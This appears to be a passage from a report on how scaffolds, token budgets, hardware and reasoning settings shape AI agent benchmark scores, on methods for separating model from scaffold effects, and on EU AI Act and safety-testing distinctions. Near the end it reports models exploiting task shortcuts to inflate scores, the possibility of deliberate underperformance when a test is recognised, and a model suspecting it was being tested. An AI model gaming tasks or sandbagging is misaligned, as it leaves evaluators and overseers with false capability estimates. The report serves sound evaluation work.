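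Their results also show that a single run can be misleading. On the easier tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the first run left at most 0.2 points between the best and worst of the three scaffolds. When Liu and Han repeated it, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been statistically significant if they had done only that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

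Some pairings of scaffold and model still had real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because of the outputs that broke off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it did better than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, solving 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

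Harness-Bench found a similar effect across more varied work. Its 300 tasks range from repairing software to updating business records, and it gives partial credit. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, the best and worst of seven scaffolds scored 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so chance would produce some gap even between identical scaffolds. If chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about four points on average.

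Yao and colleagues also chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, although the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. Most of the apparent advantage of matching scaffolds to models therefore didn't carry over to new tasks. The scaffold mattered much more for the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose, where it kept requesting tools that didn't exist.

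These results are compatible with the large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Well-developed scaffolds seem to give similar scores as long as the scaffold, the model and the benchmark work together correctly. When they don't, the score can fall sharply, and readers can't tell from the score alone that the model wasn't the cause.

### Why a light scaffold can use more tokens

Scaffolds can still differ a good deal in cost. For the same model on the same tasks, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A simple formula explains why the difference depends on the model. If the preamble has P tokens, each step adds d tokens to the history, and the agent takes n steps, then

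total input = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, because each step sends the whole history back to the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest tasks, agents averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. If each step added 1,000 tokens and neither scaffold shortened the history, Claude Code would use 7.1 million input tokens and mini-SWE-agent 10.0 million, even though Claude Code's preamble is about 20 times as long. The lightest scaffold also used the most tokens in the actual runs. Under a fixed token budget, such a difference could determine which agent finishes.

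### Reasoning effort, budgets and hardware

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. Some of these results are probably due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, a difference of only four of 45 tasks. The labels also differ between companies. In these tests, "high" meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean.

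Limits on output and time matter most when an agent is close to finishing. Liu and Han raised the output limit for Qwen3.8-27B on 73 tasks where OpenCode had reached it. The model passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, a gain just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Longer time limits probably also helped Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Internet access can change what a benchmark measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human-written repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

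The hardware also affects scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, even briefly. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than at the strictest level.

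Increasing the resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks it couldn't have solved with fewer resources. On one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Which models look better at programming therefore depends partly on how much memory the machine has.

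The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Three points is half of the gain on SWE-bench Verified during the plateau of early 2026.

The connection to a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. Companies that host open models sometimes cut off outputs or return errors, and Epoch AI found that they served new models worse than established ones. So a new model can look weak for its first few weeks because of faults on other companies' servers.

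### Models trained for a particular scaffold

Developers increasingly train models on records of work in a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points in another scaffold, while the scores of other models varied far less. A low score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore mean that the model learned tools and habits for a different one.

The clearest example may be Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues had tested it in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then ran several Claude models in Claude Code, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) compares the results.

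| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 seemed to fail more than half of the tasks and to be worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. In Claude Code, it scored 36 points higher than Opus 4.1. Correcting grading errors then raised its score to 95%, with two tasks failed, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The score rose this far within about a week.

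Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. Later results give little support for the idea that models generally need their own company's scaffold. On the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 73.1 in the independent scaffold OpenClaw. However, the better results that CAIS got from OpenAI's models in Codex do support the idea. Training a model for a scaffold can help, but the benefit varies too much between models for anyone to assume it.

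### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

A scaffold that worked well for last year's models can lower the scores of this year's. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, agent environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Epoch AI didn't publish a separate figure for each change, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown.

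Anyone relying on the old results would have underestimated those models. Comparing old results with new ones would overstate how much newer models have improved. Suppose a model scored 60% before the upgrade and would score 68% after it, and a newer model scores 70% in the new set-up. Eight points of the newer model's apparent ten-point gain come from the upgrade. Epoch AI's default chart avoids this error by showing only results from the new version.

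The new scaffold is still a simple loop, but it has a command-line tool and two editing tools, one in the style Anthropic's models use and one in the style OpenAI's models use. A day after the upgrade, Epoch AI also added Claude Code and Codex as alternatives, which better show the most a model can do. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, matters especially in safety testing, where a weak scaffold could hide a dangerous ability.

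## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model

Nobody can divide a single score into points from the model and points from the scaffold, because neither can solve any tasks without the other. Differences between scores are easier to attribute. When two models run in the same scaffold and one scores ten points more, the gap must come from the models or from chance. Researchers who have results for several models in several scaffolds can estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold.

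### Three scores for one model

A model that has run in several scaffolds has several scores, and there are three ways to reduce them to one.

- Its score in one fixed scaffold shows how it compares with other models when everything else is the same.
- Its average over scaffolds shows how well it is likely to do in a scaffold that somebody else will choose.
- Its best score over scaffolds shows what it can do with software that suits it.

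These can put models in different orders. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five current models in the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks. Three of the models had these results on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | In OpenHands | In PI | Average of four scaffolds | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 40.9% | 57.1% |
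| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 31.7% | 39.3% | 42.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 points in PI, a scaffold with few features. GPT-6 Astra has the higher average and the higher best score. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 have almost the same average, but their best scores differ by 14 points.

All three scores have weaknesses. A ranking from one fixed scaffold may not hold in others. An average depends on which scaffolds are included. Adding Anthropic's own Claude Code, where Claude Opus 5 scored 49.2%, would raise that model's average to 42.5%, but Li and colleagues ran no other model in Claude Code. The best score tends to be too high because choosing the highest score favors lucky runs. If chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of four equally good scaffolds will score about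 3 points too high on average, and trying more scaffolds increases the error. The search for the best scaffold also has to be repeated for each kind of work, since the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models.

### Ability as a sum of two parts

Public leaderboards seldom have enough results for an average over scaffolds, because most models appear in only one or two. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fill the gaps with item response theory. They give each model an ability θ_m and each scaffold an ability θ_s, and assume that an agent's ability is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent solves task j is then

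σ(θ_m + θ_s − b_j),

where b_j is the task's difficulty. This allowed them to combine four coding benchmarks that have few agents in common but share many models and scaffolds.

In their estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61, the scaffold mini-SWE-agent −0.46, and a version of OpenHands 0.55. An average task from GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make programs run faster, has a difficulty of 2.91. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 32% chance of solving it in mini-SWE-agent and 56% in OpenHands. On an average task from SWE-bench Verified, with a difficulty of −0.87, the chances are 95% and 98%. The same difference in scaffold ability raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points on the harder task and 3 on the easier one. The same scaffold can therefore seem important on one benchmark and irrelevant on another.

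Ge and colleagues tested several ways of combining the model's and scaffold's abilities by hiding some SWE-bench Verified results and predicting them. They measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Adding the abilities gave 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. A good scaffold can fully make up for a weak model if only the larger ability matters, whereas the weaker part limits the agent if only the smaller one does. The test hardly distinguishes these rules, probably because most of its accuracy comes from estimating which tasks are hard, so it is weak evidence that the abilities combine by addition.

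A better check uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose creators ran many models in a single scaffold called Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated each model's ability from those runs alone, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with their estimates from all scaffolds together. Some of this agreement was automatic, because the combined estimates included the Terminus 2 runs and the average model had run in only two other scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) repeated the comparison after removing the Terminus 2 runs from the combined estimates. The correlation was still 0.95 for the 25 models with both kinds of result. Models that do well in other scaffolds therefore generally do well in Terminus 2, and the method does seem to recover something about the model.

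The estimates of scaffold ability are less reliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, and those that happened to be paired with a strong model tend to have high estimates. Of the four benchmarks, only Terminal-Bench 2.0 has results for Claude Code, which ranks 65th because Claude Opus 4.5 did better there in four other scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, the same model scored far higher in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold. A single estimate per scaffold may not hold across benchmarks, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may not hold across models either, as more developers train a model alongside a particular scaffold.

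### A term for each pair

The additive formula has no room for a scaffold that suits one model better than another. Bulut, who studies educational measurement, adds a third term for the particular pair:

ability of the agent = θ_m + θ_s + δ_ms.

If a model's ability is 1 and a scaffold's is 0.5, the agent's predicted ability is their sum, 1.5. If the agent's results imply an ability of 1.1, the pair term is the difference, −0.4. Bulut estimates how much each term varies across agents and reports each variance as a share of the total variance.

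On all 166 usable runs of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated variance is 1.66 for models (53% of the total), 1.19 for scaffolds (38%) and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs (9%). However, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, a high score could be due to the model, the scaffold or both. The split between them then depends mainly on the fit's starting assumptions, so the 38% for scaffolds is hard to trust.

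Bulut therefore repeated the analysis after removing models with only one scaffold and scaffolds with only one model, until every remaining model had at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had at least two models. This left 35 runs of 10 models in 10 scaffolds. In this subset the shares, with wide 95% intervals, are 81% for the model (54% to 93%), 14% for the scaffold (2% to 39%) and 5% for the pair (2% to 14%).

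The model's share rose from 53% to 81% mainly because the variance between models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. Scaffolds matter only somewhat less in these runs, as their variance fell from 1.19 to 0.85. If the variance between models had stayed at 1.66, the model's share would have been 59%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has better data for this purpose. Leaderboard submissions are supposed to include five attempts per task, and 29 of the 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. Across 143 runs, the shares are 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the particular pairing of the two. The intervals are narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold.

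Scaffolds matter more than their 8% share of the variance suggests, because variance is based on squared differences, which make the smaller of two effects look smaller still. The standard deviation between scaffolds is about 0.47 units of ability. For an average model on a task of medium difficulty, moving from a scaffold one standard deviation below average to one standard deviation above raises the chance of success from 38% to 62%. GPT-5's scores on this leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

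Knowing the scaffold still does little to improve a prediction of an agent's score. Bulut hid 36 SWE-bench Verified runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. The formula's predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 when using the average of the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the formula did slightly better than the model average, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9.

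### Do scaffolds suit some models better than others?

Ge and colleagues concluded that the model and the scaffold contribute separately to an agent's score, with no added effect from how they are paired. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same SWE-bench Verified submissions. They measured the score gap between two scaffolds with one model, then with another. In six of nine such comparisons, the two gaps differed by more than chance would explain.

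Liu and colleagues counted solved tasks, though, and equal differences in ability can produce unequal differences in solved tasks, as the GSO example shows. Some of their results might therefore appear even if abilities added perfectly. Better evidence comes from cases where changing the model reverses which scaffold scores higher, because adding abilities can't produce a reversal. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent from the software company EPAM did better than the scaffold Agentless, but with GPT-4o it scored 26%, while Agentless scored at least 38%.

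Even this reversal may be due more to differences between versions than to fit between model and scaffold. EPAM submitted its agent three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Bulut's pair term has the same problem, because it includes not only any real fit but also variation between identical runs and differences the labels don't show, such as a newer version or more attempts.

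The pair variance is also sensitive to bad data. Bulut found two submissions whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including these two submissions would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

The pair term differs significantly from zero on both of Bulut's benchmarks, so Ge and colleagues' formula is not exactly right. But Bulut's prediction errors are small, so the formula is a good approximation for models in general. When two models are closely matched, the pair term can still determine which scores higher, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

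### An experiment in which the scaffold dominated

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice among models of similar strength. They tested this with three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the history and retried failures, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The scores below are percentages averaged over two runs, and the variances are in squared percentage points.

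| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1's average over the three scaffolds is 58.17. Its scores lie 5.67 and 1.67 below that and 7.33 above it, so the variance is

(5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²) / 3 = 29.56.

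In the minimal scaffold, the three models average 53.17. GLM-5.1 is 0.67 below, GPT-5.4 is 1.83 above and Kimi K2.6 is 1.17 below, which gives

(0.67² + 1.83² + 1.17²) / 3 = 1.72.

The three scaffold variances average 18.48 and the three model variances 2.37, so the ratio is 7.8.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that both averages also contain the effect of the particular pairing of model and scaffold. With that effect separated out, the scaffold accounts for 16.67 (88% of the total), the model for 0.56 (3%) and the pairing for 1.81 (9%). The split is nearly reversed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model accounted for 88%.

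### Why the results disagree

Zhang and colleagues used a coding leaderboard to choose three nearly equal models, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They also designed the scaffolds to differ, and made one of them bare. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 30 points lower in every scaffold, the average scaffold variance would have stayed at 18.48, but the average model variance would have risen to about 221, making the model seem 12 times as important as the scaffold.

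The differences between their models are also close to what chance would produce. Neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically disagree on about 12% of the tasks, according to Liu and colleagues. If two equally good models disagree on 12 tasks out of 100, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The scores of three such models would have a variance of about 4 on average, which is more than the 2.37 in the experiment.

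Running each combination twice doesn't solve this problem, because both runs used the same 100 tasks. The two runs never differed by more than one point, which is surprising because Bjarnason and colleagues usually found standard deviations of more than one point between runs on five times as many tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also count six reversals in nine comparisons, where one model leads another in one scaffold but trails it in another. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is a single attempt out of 200. The scaffold's effect is much clearer, because every model improved at each step from minimal to full, with total gains of 8.5 to 13 points.

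Li and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of models and tasks matters, because it used the same five models and four scaffolds throughout. TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general tasks done in a terminal, produced close scores, while the harder Terminal-Bench 4 spread the models far apart. Applying the same calculation to their scores gives these shares:

| Experiment | Gap between best and worst model, averaged over scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
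|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 points | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 7 points | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 47 points | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The pair column includes the effect of chance, because Li and colleagues counted only one run of each task. The model's share grows as the models being compared get further apart, so no single percentage applies in general.

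Bulut's results support comparisons across the wide range of models on a leaderboard. If one model scores 30% and another 75%, the scaffold is unlikely to explain most of the gap, although a badly matched scaffold still can. Zhang and colleagues' results apply to someone choosing among models of similar strength. That person may gain more from a better scaffold than from switching models, and shouldn't trust small differences between scores from different scaffolds. The results don't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, and Zhang and colleagues say that their ratio of 7.8 is not universal. Model and scaffold mattered about equally in the TUA-Bench figures, which are a fairer test of their argument than their own experiment because the scaffolds were all meant for real use and the models were close in strength but not almost identical.

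### Tests outside coding

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 attempts at scientific tasks in Corral, a set of test environments. The tasks came from eight domains and ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying the ions in a sample. The researchers used separate questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then predicted success from those measurements, the scaffold and the task. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the prediction explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

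These percentages aren't comparable with Bulut's, because the total includes differences between tasks. The design also favoured the model, as Zhang and colleagues' design favoured the scaffold. The three models varied widely in strength, from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two scaffolds were both simple loops. Switching between these loops made little difference, but the study didn't test how much a more elaborate scaffold would help.

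Ríos-García and colleagues go further and conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. Another of their experiments gives this some support. They inserted steps from earlier successful attempts into the agent's history, which is more help than any ordinary scaffold provides. In a routine domain, one or two steps raised success above its usual level. In domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

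Wang and colleagues' medical experiment has a more balanced design. They ran every combination of five open models and five scaffolds three times on 107 tasks. The repeated runs let them separate the effect of a particular pairing of model and scaffold from chance. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the pairing for 12% and differences between identical runs for 18%.

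On questions about long patient histories, whether the scaffold or the model accounted for more variance also depended on which models were included. The scaffold variance was 0.64 times the model variance with all five models, but 1.45 times with only the three main models.

The scaffolds differed mostly in whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds for each of the five models on calculations and on patient histories, making ten comparisons. The share of questions answered varied by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions the model answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. A low score in one scaffold may therefore mean that the run ended before the model answered, not that the model lacked medical knowledge.

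Scaffolds also affect models differently outside coding. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled test on web research questions, the same change of scaffold multiplied the baseline model's odds of success by 3.6 but more than halved the odds for Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

### Proposals for reporting scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons that run all the models in one fixed scaffold or test several models in each of several scaffolds. In either case, they want evaluators to disclose the scaffold in full.

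Using a fixed scaffold is cheaper. Bulut recommends running every new model in a reference scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, which was already used in 39 of the 166 SWE-bench Verified runs. But any standard scaffold suits some models better than others. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, OpenHands suited Claude Opus 5 and PI suited GPT-6 Astra.

The smallest crossed design runs two models in each of two scaffolds, with the same tasks, limits and grading throughout. Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to report the variance across models and across scaffolds, the size of the pair effect, and the number of times two models swap ranks. Their own experiment involved 1,800 attempts and cost $216. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of one full run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so running five models once in each of four scaffolds would cost $7,000 to $10,000.

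Detecting small differences also requires repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Bulut's method saves some of this work by choosing each task to match the agent's estimated ability so far. With 25 tasks chosen this way, the estimated score was within 3.2 points of the full result on average. That is accurate enough to fill in a table of models and scaffolds, but not to distinguish the top scorers.

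Fully disclosing the harness takes the least effort. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists time and step limits, tools, context handling, retry and stopping rules, logs, output checks, and permissions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies the parts of coding scaffolds from their source code, so that researchers can change one part, such as the loop, and keep the rest the same. Vats and Golev want evaluators to treat the model and harness together as what they are testing, and to report the combination's cost and typical failures next to its score.

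Liu and colleagues examined 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions and found that only 61 named a single model in a usable form. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared under two different spellings. They propose a standard machine-readable entry for the model, the scaffold, its version and the number of attempts. They also recommend publishing groups of similar agents instead of exact ranks, because none of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 differed significantly.

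Disclosing the scaffold lets readers see when two scores came from different scaffolds, but finding out what the scores would have been in the same one requires running the models again. Bulut and Liu and colleagues advise anyone choosing a model for actual use to test the candidates in the scaffold they will work in.

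## Models and systems in law and safety testing

A company that trains a model often has little control over the products other firms build with it, and those firms can't change how it was trained. The European Union's AI Act therefore has separate rules for models and systems. Safety evaluators also have to decide whether they are testing a model or a system.

### Two definitions in the EU AI Act

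Under the Act's definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

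The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. Claude Code is therefore an AI system, and the Claude model inside it is a general-purpose AI model.

The rules for systems depend mainly on what they are for, and the strictest apply to prohibited and high-risk uses. For models, the main division is between ordinary general-purpose models and those with systemic risk, according to Freshfields. The European Commission says providers of models with systemic risk must notify it, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, lists measures that providers can take to comply. Guidance on high-risk systems has come more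 slowly. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists only draft guidelines, from May 2026, on which systems count as high-risk.

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool that sorts job applications with a Claude model. Anthropic Ireland, which Anthropic names as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, is responsible for the model, and the recruitment firm is responsible for the tool. Modulos, a compliance company, points out that if an employer using such a tool replaces the model but keeps the purpose the same, the employer's legal duties don't change. But the tool's error rate may change a great deal, so the old test results no longer apply.

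A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A firm that changes only the scaffold uses no training computation, so it doesn't become a model provider under this test, even if results improve as much as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

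### How the Commission judges generality

Under its guidelines of 18 July 2025, the European Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose by its training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and its type of output, not by benchmark scores. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions both ways. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes one from the guidelines, a model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech and is therefore too narrow to qualify.

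A second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, creates a presumption that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone has tested the model, and a different scaffold or a leaked answer doesn't affect it. But computation is an imperfect guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Those models could still exceed the EU threshold, but a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed some of the most capable models of the year.

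### What evaluators and buyers need to measure

Safety evaluators look for the most a model could do with any plausible scaffold and budget, because a malicious user will look for a setup that works. A buyer wants to know how well one product will do on average with its own scaffold, limits and safeguards.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For claims about what a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. For comparisons between systems, it recommends holding the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. The set-up has to be credible because a scaffold that contained the solution would let almost any model pass.

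The budget is often the hardest part to settle. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on simulated computer networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on capability. OpenAI says it describes performance with the scaffold and budget used, and is not "a measured capability ceiling". Evaluators can also report the expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $50 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $1,000, which an attacker may be able to afford even though most attempts fail.

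A high score isn't automatically evidence of capability either. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes exploited shortcuts in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises a test. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test.

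Safeguards can hide a capability too, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with the same weights. Fable has more safeguards and is for general use, while access to Mythos is restricted. For some biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. Even that version sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspects its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the finished model's, so its scores may still understate what the finished model can do.

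For a buyer, the refusals are part of the product. Digital Applied (2026), reporting on the system card for the earlier Fable 5, says that 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench triggered a safeguard and continued with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose the main model solves 90% of tasks when it works alone and 75% when the weaker one takes over. The buyer's expected score is then

0.791 × 90% + 0.209 × 75% = 87%.

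A safety evaluator would want the 90%, and a customer the 87%.

### A model that fails one test and passes another

In an invented example, a dangerous-capability test asks an agent to take control of a practice computer network, which takes about 30 steps. In a basic scaffold, the agent fails all 20 attempts because the scaffold drops old results and the model loses track of what it has found. When a second team gives the same model ten times the token budget and a scaffold that summarises the history and retries failed commands, it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. OpenAI describes the same mechanism and reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own practice networks when the scaffold preserved important context.

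| | After the failure in the basic scaffold | After the success in the better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | This set-up rarely or never succeeds. The model may still have the capability. | The model has the capability, so the duties attached to it are relevant. Products that contain it may still be safe. |
| Developer | More elicitation is needed before ruling the capability out. | Every product that uses the model needs suitable safeguards, including those with basic scaffolds. |
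| Customer | A product with this scaffold and budget is unlikely to do this kind of work. | A product with another scaffold or stronger safeguards may still fail or refuse. |

The basic scaffold had no successes in 20 attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The second result is a 30% success rate. If each attempt costs $200, one success at that rate costs about $670 on average.

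The two results don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be a mistake. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task with suitable software, and no number of failures in a poor scaffold would prove it incapable. The developer also can't dismiss the success as the scaffold's work, since anyone with sufficient access to the model could build a similar scaffold.

### How Anthropic uses a general index

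Testing every dangerous capability separately takes a lot of work, and the hardest tests soon become too easy. Anthropic says recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI research tasks, so it no longer uses those tasks to test for dangerous capabilities. Developers increasingly look at general measures of capability as well.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve such automation. To assess the second condition, Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's ECI. Values on the two indexes aren't comparable. When Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026, it combined results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most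 of them internal.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the models that set new records on the index into an earlier and a later group, fits a straight line to each, and divides the later slope by the earlier. If the record rose by 10 points a year before the split and 20 after it, the ratio would be 2. For the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the split was placed. That model's score was uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

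A steeper line doesn't show what caused the change. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress because experiments also need computing power. The public can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic kept the details of the research confidential, though it gave external reviewers more information.

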